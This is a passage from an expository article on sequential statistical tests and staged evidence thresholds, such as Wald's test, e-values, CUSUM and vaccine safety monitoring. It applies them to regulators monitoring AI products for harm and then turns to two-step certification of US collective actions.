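| 2% | 0.02 × 0.6931 − 0.98 × 0.01015 = 0.00391 | 0.90 × 2.890 − 0.10 × 2.251 = 2.376 | about 610 |
| 1% | 0.01 × 0.6931 − 0.99 × 0.01015 = −0.00312 | 0.05 × 2.890 − 0.95 × 2.251 = −1.994 | about 640 |

A test that fixes its size in advance needs about

[(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 1.282 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) / 0.01]² ≈ 1,180 uses

for the same two risks, where 1.645 and 1.282 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 10%. An authority that reviews 100 uses a day would therefore reach a conclusion in a little over six days on average, instead of twelve. The table ignores one complication. The ratio doubles at each harmful outcome, so it usually jumps past 18 rather than landing on it, which makes the real averages slightly longer and false alarms slightly rarer.

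Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low as this test's needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The MIT notes call this result unexpectedly strong. No test can shorten the average wait when the rate is 2% without making more errors, even if it takes longer when the rate is 1%. The proof assumes two fully specified hypotheses, one of which is true, and independent observations that all follow the same probabilities.

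The saving is similar in other cases. In *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, Ramdas and Wang (2024) simulated a test of whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time, with a 5% risk of error in either case. The best fixed-length test takes 280 tosses, while Wald's takes about 138 on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it is biased. For coins that fit neither hypothesis, Wald's test takes 76 tosses on average if the coin lands heads 65% of the time, but 235 if it lands heads 55% of the time. Each test detects the 55% coin's bias only about half the time.

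Wald's test is certain to stop eventually, although there is no upper limit on how long a single run can take. Clinical trials seldom used it. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that this may be because the test runs on for ever when the truth lies between the two hypotheses, which overstates the problem. In the AI example, the average wait is close to its longest at a rate of about 1.44%, where the ratio tends neither to rise nor to fall, and even then it is about 925 uses. At that rate the test raises an alarm 44% of the time, so an authority that considers 1.4% unacceptable has chosen the wrong pair of hypotheses.

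### Repeated looks at an ordinary test

Many people who watch data accumulate run an ordinary significance test every so often and stop the first time the result is significant at the 5% level. If there is no real effect, a single test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Because they stop at the first significant result, each further test raises the overall chance of a false alarm.

Five tests at the 5% significance level, each on separate data, would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The false-alarm rate rises more slowly when each test includes all the earlier data, because the results are then correlated. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that, with normally distributed data and equally spaced tests, the rate is about 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 32% after fifty, which is about a year of weekly checks. As Ramdas and Wang point out, an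 analyst who never stops testing will typically get a significant result sooner or later, even if there is no real effect.

The chance of a false positive grows with each look at the data, so the analyst has to count every look, including those with no significant result. McPherson showed in 1974 that an analyst who plans ten looks can keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% by requiring significance at the 1.07% level each time, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

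*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) reports a simulated trial of a treatment with no effect. With 143 participants in each group, 45 did well in one group and 29 in the other, a difference of 11 percentage points that was significant at the 5% level. The difference had not been significant with 142 in each group. By the end of the trial, the groups still differed by 16 people, but that was only 4.5 percentage points, well within the range of chance. Anyone who had stopped the trial with 143 in each group would have reported an effect that did not exist.

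### Boundaries for a planned number of looks

Trial statisticians usually fix the number of looks at the data in advance and set a boundary for each, called a group sequential boundary, so that the overall false-alarm rate stays at 5%. Stuart Pocock's version uses the same significance level at every look, while Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's is extremely strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. The table gives both sets of boundaries as p-values for five equally spaced looks. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, so a smaller p-value means stronger evidence.

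| Share of planned data | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 40% | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 60% | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 80% | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 100% | 0.016 | 0.041 |

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the general formulas for the Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming methods. Both divide the observed difference by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. Pocock's method stops the trial when this ratio exceeds a constant, 2.41 for five looks. The O'Brien-Fleming method divides a constant by the square root of the fraction of the planned information collected so far. With five equally spaced looks, its boundary falls from 2.04 × √5 = 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last.

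Pocock's boundary finds large effects sooner, but a trial that ends with a p-value of 0.03 fails even though it would have succeeded with no early looks. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary makes the final test only slightly stricter than it would be with no early looks. In simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that one early look under their method raised the maximum sample size from 500 to no more than 519.

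A Brazilian trial of a procedure to remove clots from stroke patients shows how stopping early can reduce the number of patients a trial needs. Ciolino and colleagues report that the investigators had planned for 690 patients. After 174 had completed follow-up, the p-value was 0.004, below the plan's threshold of 0.0125 for stopping at that point, so they stopped the trial. The estimated benefit hardly changed when they included data from the other patients already enrolled.

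Trials can also have futility boundaries, which mark when to give up. An American trial of intensive glucose control after a stroke set one for each of its four interim analyses and crossed the last after enrolling 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients. About a fifth of the patients in each group had done well. An authority that investigates possible AI harms also needs a futility boundary. Ciolino and colleagues advise against making these boundaries binding, since a monitoring committee may know something relevant that the calculation leaves out.

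### E-values

Group sequential boundaries suit trials, which have a planned size. An authority monitoring a product in use often has no planned end date, and it may check the data in response to outside events, such as a call from a newspaper. E-values are a newer measure of evidence designed for this situation. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Here, the null hypothesis is that the product is harmless. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if that hypothesis is true.

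Wald's running ratio is an e-value. Suppose a bettor starts with $1, doubles the money at each harmful outcome and loses about 1% of it at each harmless one. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1,

so the game is fair. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that a fair game ever multiplies the stake by 20 is at most one in 20, however long the bettor plays. An authority that acts only when the ratio reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm about this product. It can look after every use and stop for any reason. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) includes among the permitted reasons that "your boss tells you to".

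E-values also allow a study to continue after an inconclusive result. Ramdas and Wang imagine that the 280 coin tosses have failed to show a bias. Under an ordinary 5% test, the scientist has used up the permitted risk of a false alarm, so further tosses cannot validly make the result significant. With e-values, the scientist can toss the coin 50 more times and multiply the new e-value by the first. If a first study of an AI product gives an e-value of 4 and a fresh one gives 5, the total is 20. Another regulator can run the second study, even if it decides to do so because the first looked promising.

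This flexibility can require more data. Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, gives an example in which an e-value produces a margin of error about 1.4 times as wide as the standard one, so matching it would take nearly twice as much data. Systematic work on e-values began only in 2019, and many common problems still lack good ones. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the threshold of 20 is stricter than necessary if the authority commits to a time limit. But an authority that sets a lower threshold for a twelve-month inquiry and then extends it may lose its protection against false alarms. An authority that expects an extension should use the threshold of 20 from the start.

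### Strict early, lenient early

O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries seem to count against staged thresholds. With a fifth of the data in, a trial needs a result that chance would produce only about five times in a million to stop early. A staged rule lets an authority act at the same point on evidence that would fail an ordinary 5% test. Both are meant to deal with early data, which are unreliable in either case.

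The two rules differ in what happens when the evidence crosses the boundary. A trial ends whenever the evidence crosses the boundary for benefit, whether at the first look or the last, and doctors may then start using the treatment. All five looks share a 5% risk of a false alarm about that one final decision, so it makes sense to allot very little of it to the early looks, when the data are unstable. Under a staged rule, the early look leads only to a less burdensome action, and the more burdensome one has to wait until the evidence meets the higher threshold set for it.

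In the earlier example, a needless temporary restriction cost $2 million and a needless ban cost $100 million. If a lenient rule flags 14% of harmless products at some point, it costs an average of 0.14 × $2 million = $0.28 million per harmless product when each flag leads to the restriction, and $14 million when each flag leads to the ban. An authority could therefore, without inconsistency, apply the lenient rule for the restriction and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries for the ban to the same data.

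This works only if the restriction is cheap. If a needless restriction has a one-in-five chance of becoming permanent, its expected cost rises from $2 million to $21.6 million. The lenient rule then costs about $3 million per harmless product, more than ten times its cost without that risk. The early look is now partly a final decision, so the case for strictness at early looks applies to it.

Medical researchers already combine the two approaches. A COVID-19 trial of chloroquine and other drugs planned to analyse its results at 25%, 50% and 75% of enrolment. Its protocol, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, sets the boundaries at 4.33, 2.96 and 2.36 standard errors for benefit, and at 2.37, 2.37 and 2.36 for serious side effects. At the first analysis, far weaker evidence was therefore enough to cross the boundary for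 harm than the one for benefit. Researchers can stop giving people an experimental drug without proving that it is dangerous, and according to the protocol, definitive proof of harm was not the purpose of the study.

Ciolino and colleagues say that when a trial raises safety concerns, investigators may temporarily stop enrolling patients while they find out whether the treatment is responsible. They can keep collecting evidence in the meantime. In a trial of atabecestat, an Alzheimer's drug, investigators stopped the doses because of serious liver problems after 557 of a planned 1,650 people had joined, but they followed the participants for another six months. In the published results, they reported that the drug had also worsened cognition.

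Wald's test has two final conclusions and a region between them in which the analyst keeps collecting data. Wald calculated how many observations this takes but did not consider what should happen to the product in the meantime. A staged threshold restricts the product, rather than banning it, while the evidence is in that middle region. Suppose the official who saw a 15% chance of harm now takes "harm" to mean a rate of 2% rather than 1%. By the cost formula, the restriction is worthwhile before any data arrive, and it remains the best choice while the running ratio is between about 0.23 and 5.5. Below that range the official should lift the restriction, and above it a ban is better.

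Those boundaries are right only if no more evidence is coming. If more is coming, it is better to wait for a more extreme ratio, whether higher or lower. The official's estimated probability of harm would be 76% at Wald's upper boundary of 18 and just under 2% at the lower boundary of 0.105, so it would be reasonable to stop at either.

### Evidence in proportion to the action

Grünwald extends the idea to any number of actions. His example is a vaccine that may or may not work. The government can do nothing, or it can vaccinate everyone over 60, everyone over 40, or the whole population. If the vaccine does not work, the three programmes waste 20, 100 and 500 times the average loss the government is willing to risk. Grünwald's rule is to choose the largest programme whose multiple is no higher than the e-value. An e-value of 20 therefore justifies vaccinating people over 60, and vaccinating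 everyone requires an e-value of 500.

This is a staged threshold in which the evidence required rises in exact proportion to the loss from acting needlessly. Grünwald proves that it keeps the average loss from needless action within the chosen limit, however many actions there are. The limit holds even if officials think of new actions after seeing the data, as governments usually do.

P-values do not have this property. Suppose the government vaccinates people over 60 at a p-value of 1/20, people over 40 at 1/100 and everyone at 1/500. If the vaccine does not work, the average loss, as a multiple of the limit, is

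(1/20 − 1/100) × 20 + (1/100 − 1/500) × 100 + (1/500) × 500 = 0.8 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.6.

The loss can grow without limit as the government adds more steps. A regulator that ties harsher sanctions to smaller p-values will make the same mistake, even if each step looks reasonable by itself.

For the AI product, suppose the authority will accept an average loss of $100,000 from needless action. It may then restrict the product at an e-value of 2,000,000/100,000 = 20 and ban it at 100,000,000/100,000 = 1,000. If the rate of harm really is 2%, the running ratio reaches 20 after about 770 uses on average and 1,000 after about 1,770, so the restriction would be in place for about 1,000 uses before the ban.

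An e-value of 1,000 is a far higher threshold than the ratio of 5.5 at which a ban was justified under the cost formula. It is higher because Grünwald's rule limits only the cost of false alarms and does not account for the prior probability of harm or what the ban would save. To allow a ban at 5.5, the authority would have to accept an average loss of about $18 million on harmless products.

An authority that trusts its initial estimate can use the cost formula, while one whose estimate the public would dispute has good reason to want a guarantee that does not rely on it. But the second authority should account for misses when it sets the limit, because a very low limit delays action against real harms, and Grünwald's guarantee does not prevent that delay.

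### What the guarantees depend on

The theory supports acting on weak evidence when the action is light, checking the data as often as one likes with a suitable boundary, and adding new studies to old ones. But not every kind of evidence can be given a number. The news story that opened the Waymo inquiry had no likelihood ratio, because nobody knew how often such stories appear about cars that work properly. Even with 19 recorded incidents, Wald's test also requires the number of times the cars did stop for a school bus. In many cases the first-stage decision will rest on judgment, and formal testing can begin only once that stage has produced countable data.

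Testing 1% against 2% also assumes that people have agreed on what counts as a harmful outcome and that a rate of 1% is tolerable. A test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice will not detect that it makes users lonely. The calculations further assume that cases are independent and that the rate stays the same. One user who provokes five harmful answers in an afternoon could alone push the ratio past 18. Detecting that a previously safe system has become harmful requires methods designed to detect changes in the rate.

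Biased data do more damage than small samples. Suppose the true rate is 1%, but harmful uses are twice as likely as harmless ones to reach the authority, because people complain about them. The rate in the authority's records is then

(2 × 0.01) / (2 × 0.01 + 0.99) ≈ 2%,

and the test raises a false alarm almost 90% of the time instead of 5%. If the true rate is 2% and a company leaves half the harmful cases out of its logs, the recorded rate is about 1%, and the test misses the harm about 95% of the time. Collecting more cases in the same way makes the authority more confident of the wrong answer. A random sample of a few hundred uses would be worth more than thousands of complaints.

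The analyst may also have to estimate the probabilities. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method that scores each step of a language model's work and keeps a running ratio of how likely those scores are for a wrong answer to how likely they are for a right one. If the analyst knows those probabilities exactly, a threshold of 1/α limits false alarms no matter when the analyst checks. In practice they are estimated from a sample of past answers, which might be unrepresentative, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

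Searching for many harms at once multiplies false alarms, just as repeated looks do. Of 100 harmless behaviours, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about five will look dangerous. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) draws on an e-value method that limits the expected share of alarms that are false. With 100 candidate behaviours and a limit of 5%, a single alarm needs an e-value of 100/0.05 = 2,000, but if ten behaviours each reach 200, all ten can be flagged. An investigator who tested 100 behaviours and reported only the worst, with an e-value of 25, would have very little evidence that it was dangerous.

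Auditors of AI systems make this harder to correct for by choosing each test based on what has already failed. This is a sensible way to find faults, but ordinary significance tests assume that the auditor planned the tests beforehand. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) reported that no e-value method yet existed for such audits and set out to provide one. Until auditors adopt such methods, a striking failure from an adaptive audit warrants a fresh test of that behaviour but is weak grounds for banning the model.

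## Detecting that a system has become harmful

Wald's test can tell a harm rate of 1% from one of 2% if the rate stays constant during the test, but the rate for an AI system in use may well change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists causes including model updates, a different mix of users, changes in the documents that a model searches, and deliberate attacks.

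Wald's running ratio is slow to reflect such a change because the good record from before the change offsets the evidence that follows it. While the rate is 1%, the logarithm of the ratio falls by an average of 0.00312 per use, so after 10,000 uses it is near −31. If an update then doubles the rate, the logarithm rises by an average of 0.00391 per use and takes about 8,000 more uses to return to zero.

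### Page's CUSUM rule

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, which is to stop the good record from accumulating. The rule is called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum", and for rates of 1% and 2% it works as follows:

1. Start the total at zero.
2. After each use, add the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for that result, which is 0.693 for a harmful outcome and −0.010 for a harmless one.
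3. If the total is now below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a boundary, b.

If W is the total and ℓ is the amount added, then after the nth use

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ).

A single harmful outcome raises the total from zero to 0.693, and 69 harmless uses in a row bring it back to zero. With a boundary of 3.31, five harmful outcomes in quick succession or seven within 150 uses raise an alarm. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) shows that the total always equals the evidence for a change at the most likely date, so the analyst does not have to guess when the change happened.

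Hospital monitors use the same rule. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a version in which an outcome counts as a failure if something goes wrong within a fixed number of days of treatment. Each patient can have a different expected risk, so starting to take sicker patients does not by itself set off an alarm. A chatbot monitor could likewise use a higher expected rate of harmful answers for medical questions than for cooking questions.

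### The price of fewer false alarms

A CUSUM that runs long enough will raise a false alarm. The usual measure of how often this happens is the average run length, the mean number of observations before a false alarm. False alarms come at irregular intervals, so if the average run length is 10,000 uses, there is still about a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms with simulated data. After 500 observations, the average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too little to see on a plot. CUSUM with a boundary of 2 detected the shift 60 observations later. A boundary of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

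Page had no proof that CUSUM was a good rule. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed a standard for judging it. Among all rules with at least a given average run length, the best is the one with the shortest mean delay under the worst possible date for the change and the worst possible data before it. Lorden proved that the ratio of CUSUM's delay to the best possible delay approaches 1 as false alarms become rarer. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard for any average run length, if the analyst sets the boundary to give that run length.

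*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) interprets the worst-case delay as the delay when an adversary watches the data and picks the worst moment for the change. Guarding against this is reasonable if attackers can see the monitor's current state, though the standard may seem too pessimistic. For CUSUM, the worst moment is when the total is at zero.

Lorden's result also gives the price of avoiding false alarms:

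mean delay ≈ log(average run length) / information per observation.

The information per observation is the average amount that each use adds to the total after the change. Here it is 0.00391. The formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare, so the table also gives delays calculated for boundaries that produce exactly the stated average run length.

| Average run length | Delay from the formula | Delay with an exact boundary |
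|---|---|---|
| 10,000 uses | about 2,350 uses | about 660 uses |
| 1,000,000 uses | about 3,530 uses | about 1,800 uses |

The formula gives delays that are too long because it uses an overcautious boundary. Setting b to log(10,000) = 9.21 guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 uses, but the actual average is about 4 million. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer increases the delay by half under the formula, but nearly triples it with exact boundaries. Either way, the authority waits between 1,100 and 1,200 more uses, which is less than twelve days if it reviews 100 a day.

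This trade-off is good, and it improves as the change gets larger. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer takes about 110 more uses if the update raises the rate from 1% to 5%, but about 24,000 more if the rate rises only to 1.2%.

An authority can put two boundaries on the same total, imposing the temporary restriction from the earlier example at the lower one and the ban at the higher one. Suppose the average run length is 10,000 uses for the lower boundary and one million for the higher. At 100 uses a day, a harmless product would trigger a needless restriction every 100 days on average and a needless ban every 27 years. After a harmful update, the restriction would start in about a week on average and the ban in about 18 days. While the product is harmless, needless restrictions at $2 million each would cost about $7 million a year, and needless bans at $100 million each would cost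 under $4 million a year. Banning at the lower boundary instead would cost $365 million a year.

### When the exchange fails

Rare catastrophes are the clearest exception. Suppose the rate of harmful outcomes rises from one to two per million uses. With an average run length of 100 million uses, CUSUM needs about 6.6 million uses to detect the change, during which about 13 harmful outcomes occur. That may be tolerable if the outcome is a wrong refund, but not if it is a death. For such harms, the authority has to monitor something more common that precedes them, such as near misses, or rely on tests before release.

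CUSUM also requires the analyst to know the rate before the change. If the rate was 1.44% all along and the analyst assumed 1%, the boundary of 3.31 produces a false alarm about every 1,800 uses instead of every 10,000. If the rate was actually 0.5% and an update doubles it to 1%, the monitor takes about 10,000 uses to raise an alarm, because the new rate matches the one the analyst assumed was normal.

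*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) describes a method that needs no assumed rate. After each observation, it splits the record at every possible date, compares the harm rates before and after each split, and keeps the largest difference. In simulations it performed about as well as a CUSUM supplied with the true rates before and after the change. It raises alarms less readily when harm is rare. Ross and colleagues designed it to give one false alarm every 500 observations, but at a harm rate of 1% it gave one only about every 1,000. The method needs a period before the system became harmful for comparison, so it can't detect a product that was harmful from the first day.

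Correlated reports are harder to deal with. Like Wald's test, the formula treats each observation as independent, but a widely shared story about a chatbot can prompt dozens of people to report the same fault. If every harmful outcome produces three reports, two outcomes close together, rather than five, are enough to cross the boundary of 3.31. The theory extends to dependent data, but the analyst must know how each observation depends on the earlier ones, and nobody has a good model of that for complaints about AI.

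### Warning lines and action lines

Factories had a two-threshold rule before CUSUM existed. In the 1920s and 1930s, Walter Shewhart developed control charts, on which an inspector plots the average of each new sample from a production line. Many charts have two limits on each side of the expected value. EEMUA's *Warning Limit* puts the inner limits, called warning limits, two standard deviations from the expected value. About one result in 20 should fall outside them by chance. The outer limits, called action limits, are usually at three standard deviations, and about one result in 370 should fall outside them by chance.

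A point beyond the warning line means that action may be needed, and a natural response is to take another sample at once. A point beyond the action line is grounds for stopping the process to find the fault. ISO (1993), the international standards body, explains that points accumulating in the warning zone reveal small shifts, while the action line catches sudden large ones. Two warnings in a row can be stronger evidence than one point beyond the action line, because two consecutive points above the upper warning line happen by chance about once in 1,900 tries, whereas a single point above the upper action line happens about once in 740.

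For an AI product with a normal harm rate of 1%, an authority could review uses in batches of 1,000 and expect about 10 harmful outcomes in each. The warning line would be at 16.3 harmful outcomes and the action line at 19.4. At the normal rate, about one batch in 38 would cross the warning line and about one in 300 would cross the action line. If the rate doubled, nearly 80% of batches would cross the warning line and just over half would cross the action line.

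This is the simplest form of staged threshold, and anyone can apply it by hand. Its weakness is that, apart from any rule about repeated warnings, it treats each batch separately, so a batch with 15 harmful outcomes has no effect on the next decision. Page designed CUSUM to use the information from earlier batches.

### Weekly monitoring of vaccines

The Vaccine Safety Datalink is the best-documented large-scale application of these ideas. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and four health-care organisations set it up in 1990, and it grew to cover more than nine million people at a time. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes the two failures that led the Datalink to start monitoring in near real time. The painkiller Vioxx stayed on sale until 2004, although some researchers argue that its danger to the heart was visible up to four years earlier.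 More than 500,000 infants received a rotavirus vaccine before its maker withdrew it in 1999 because it could cause a dangerous bowel obstruction.

Since 2005 analysts have run rapid cycle analysis. Each week the organisations send in counts of vaccinated people and of a few specified diagnoses, and the analysts compare the diagnoses so far with the number expected from past rates or from a comparison group. They began with Wald's test, for which they had to choose in advance how large an increase to look for. Davis explains that if a vaccine raises a risk by 20%, a test for a 20% increase will tend to find it, but a test for a doubling will tend to favour no increase.

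The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff solved the problem with the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT, which uses whichever increase fits the data best. If analysts expected μ cases and have seen a larger number, c, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

c × log(c/μ) − (c − μ).

When analysts expect 10 cases, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2 if they see 12 and about 48 if they see 20. Choosing the best-fitting increase after seeing the data inflates the ratio, so it is no longer an e-value. Analysts then have to calculate a boundary that allows for this inflation over the planned length of monitoring.

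Analysts using the maxSPRT already know when people started getting the vaccine, so the test does not search for the date of a change. An AI company also knows when it releases an update, and could start a fresh test that day. CUSUM is more useful to outsiders, who may not know that there was an update.

*Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* describes a warning signal that was later confirmed. The vaccine, MMRV, protects against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. In 2006, the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines had stated a preference for MMRV over separate injections. Weekly monitoring began in 2007, and data from about 43,000 doses given up to August of that year pointed to a doubled risk of fever-related seizures 7 to 10 days after vaccination. The researchers told the committee in February 2008, and it dropped its preference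 but left the vaccine in use.

The researchers then kept counting seizures until October 2008 and ran a formal study. They compared 83,107 children who had received MMRV with 376,354 who had received the separate injections, and checked medical charts to confirm the seizures. The risk was 1.98 times as high with MMRV (confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73), or one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses. The CDC then recommended separate injections for a young child's first dose unless the parents preferred MMRV. The earlier, weaker evidence had led only to the loss of an endorsement for MMRV.

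Another signal, from late November 2022, was not confirmed. The system had flagged strokes in people aged 65 and over who had received Pfizer's updated COVID-19 vaccine. Pink Sheet's *Reassuring Safety Inquiry But Botched Comms Leads To Mixed Headlines* reports 130 strokes within three weeks of vaccination, among about 550,000 people. Strokes seemed more common in those three weeks than in the weeks that followed. The CDC requires formal studies to confirm any signal, and in the meantime its staff check the other monitoring systems. Those systems did not show the same risk. The agencies announced the signal on 13 January 2023, about seven weeks after it appeared, and left their advice unchanged. By then Americans had received 49.5 million doses of the updated vaccines, according to slides by Klein, who directs a vaccine research centre at the health-care organisation Kaiser Permanente. A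 pause in November would have kept the vaccine from older people during a winter wave of COVID-19.

The stroke signal was typical. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports that three years of monitoring five vaccines produced ten signals. One changed national policy and the other nine were spurious. The monitors watched five to seven outcomes for each vaccine. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, as the seizure test did, chance would explain only one or two of the nine. The other causes the paper lists include imprecise background rates, changes in how doctors coded diagnoses, and unsuitable comparison groups. A stricter boundary would have done little to correct most of these problems. The system was workable because a signal led first to an internal investigation, so the nine false alarms did little harm.

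The second stage is easy to neglect. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Pfizer employees, reviewed 18 vaccine studies of this type from 2018 to 2024. Only six followed their monitoring with a more rigorous evaluation. The review found no study that applied the method to medicines other than vaccines. It suggests that vaccines suit the method because exposure is brief, harm tends to appear within a known period, and many healthy people get the vaccine within a short time. A chatbot also reaches many people quickly, but they may use it every day for years, and there is no obvious period in which to look for a harm such as dependence.

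Even weekly data are less current than they appear, because records arrive late. Gandhi and colleagues note that some studies waited 12 weeks for the records to fill in. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that sequential methods generally assume that the data used in earlier tests won't change. Hospitals break this assumption when they revise their records, and an AI company would break it by reclassifying old conversations.

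### Monitoring AI models in use

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI systems, often with e-values. Much of the work concerns a model's predictions rather than the harm it does. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes a method for monitoring whether a model's stated probabilities still match what happens. If they do, outcomes should fall evenly across the model's predicted range, and the method looks for departures from that pattern. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. On FriedmanDrift, a standard set of artificial data with built-in changes, it detected changes about as often as the strongest alternatives, but took much longer when the change affected only part of the data. This delay is a serious weakness for safety monitoring because an update may harm only one group of users.

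The most detailed comparison of false alarms and delays concerns language models that judge other models' answers. If the grades change, either the judge or the model it grades may have changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested three ways of detecting a change in the judge on two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and TL;DR. In runs with no change, the common practice of running a significance test on a moving window of recent grades raised a false alarm 75% of the time on HelpSteer2 and 67% of the time on TL;DR.

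The second method, Page–Hinkley, is closely related to CUSUM. After calibration it raised false alarms in only 8% and 3% of runs, but it detected a slight increase in the judge's leniency in only 8% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 40% on TL;DR. An e-value method kept false alarms within its limit without calibration data, and detected every kind of change in the experiment as long as its budget of check items lasted. Its average delay was also shorter, at 120 steps against 295 for an artificial change, and 205 against 248 and 140 against 165 for two changes on TL;DR. These results are consistent with Moustakides's proof, which assumes that the analyst knows how the data behave before and after the change.

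The results are much less encouraging in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), which applied e-value methods to real streams of forecasts. Detectors built to control the average run length raised an alarm in 135 of 135 runs, at every threshold tested. Their guarantee depended on an assumption about how the data behave when nothing is wrong. The real data did not satisfy it, so switching to another detector did not help. The measured benefit came from a separate part of the system that had no such guarantee, and the automatic response to the alarms caused damage. The paper concludes that such systems still need a response that does only limited damage when the alarm is wrong, as a good first-stage measure would.

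A monitor can avoid some false alarms by ignoring changes that do not matter. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor for models that predict which borrowers will default. Defaults rise everywhere in a recession, and an ordinary monitor would treat this as a fault in the model. This one takes the number of defaults each month as given and checks only whether the model still assigns higher risks to the borrowers who default. A monitor for harmful chatbot answers could do something similar when a news event changes what everyone asks about.

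A lending model's mistakes can also take a long time to show, because a borrower may default long after the model has approved the loan. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) considers monitoring substitutes for the outcomes until they are known. It describes newer methods that respond only to changes that make a model perform worse, which would spare a regulator from taking costly action over harmless changes. Nobody had yet used such methods to judge whether the evidence used to govern an AI system is still good enough.

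### What AI incident databases lack

Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories and voluntary reports. Their nearest medical equivalent is the American system that lets anyone report a suspected vaccine reaction. Davis lists its limitations: people fail to report many reactions, some reports contain unconfirmed diagnoses or events that merely followed vaccination, and the system lacks a count of people vaccinated and an unbiased comparison group. AI incident databases have the same gaps. Without a count of uses, a rise in reports after an update may mean only that more people are using the product or that journalists have taken an interest in it.

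Such reports are still valuable as a first stage. The 1999 warning about the rotavirus vaccine came from the voluntary system, and formal studies then found that the risk of bowel obstruction was more than 20 times as high in the two weeks after vaccination. In 2005 the system received a cluster of reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, after a new meningitis vaccine. But data from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which included the number of people vaccinated, showed no increase in the disorder, so vaccination continued while researchers planned a larger study.

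This requires little data. Each organisation in the Datalink sends only five to ten variables a week, mostly counts by age and sex, and keeps patients' records behind its own firewall. An AI company could define harmful outcomes in advance, count them in a random sample, and send weekly counts of uses and harmful outcomes for each version of a model. If it also kept the old version running for the first few weeks and randomly assigned users to the old or new version, the old version's users would serve as the comparison group.

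## Two-step certification in American courts

American judges have used a staged threshold since the 1980s to decide when workers may sue an employer together. At first, a judge may have only a complaint and statements from a few people, and must decide whether that is enough to justify notifying thousands of other workers about the case. Judges seldom have data like the weekly counts that vaccine monitors use.

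The Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA), the federal law on minimum wages and overtime, allows employees to sue for themselves and for "other employees similarly situated". Such a suit is called a collective action. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which protects people aged 40 and over, uses the same procedure. Employees join a collective action only if they opt in by filing a written consent. In an ordinary class action for damages, by contrast, the judgment binds every class member who does not opt out.

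People cannot opt in to a case they have never heard of, and they can lose their claims if they join late. In wage cases the limitation period is two years, or three if the employer broke the law wilfully, and it usually keeps running for each worker until that worker files a consent. Suppose an underpaid worker left the job 20 months ago. Under the two-year limit, she can recover one month of unpaid wages if she opts in three months from now, and nothing if she opts in five months from now.

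### From Lusardi to Campbell

The two-step method is named after *Lusardi v. Xerox*, an age discrimination case in a federal court in New Jersey. The court let the case begin as a collective action but broke up the group in 1987, after the parties had exchanged evidence, because its members' circumstances differed too much. Other courts adopted the same two steps. At the first, they required only a "modest factual showing" that the workers were alike. Barnes & Thornburg's *Seventh Circuit Adopts Evidence Driven Approach to Conditional Certification* (2025) calls this standard plaintiff-friendly.

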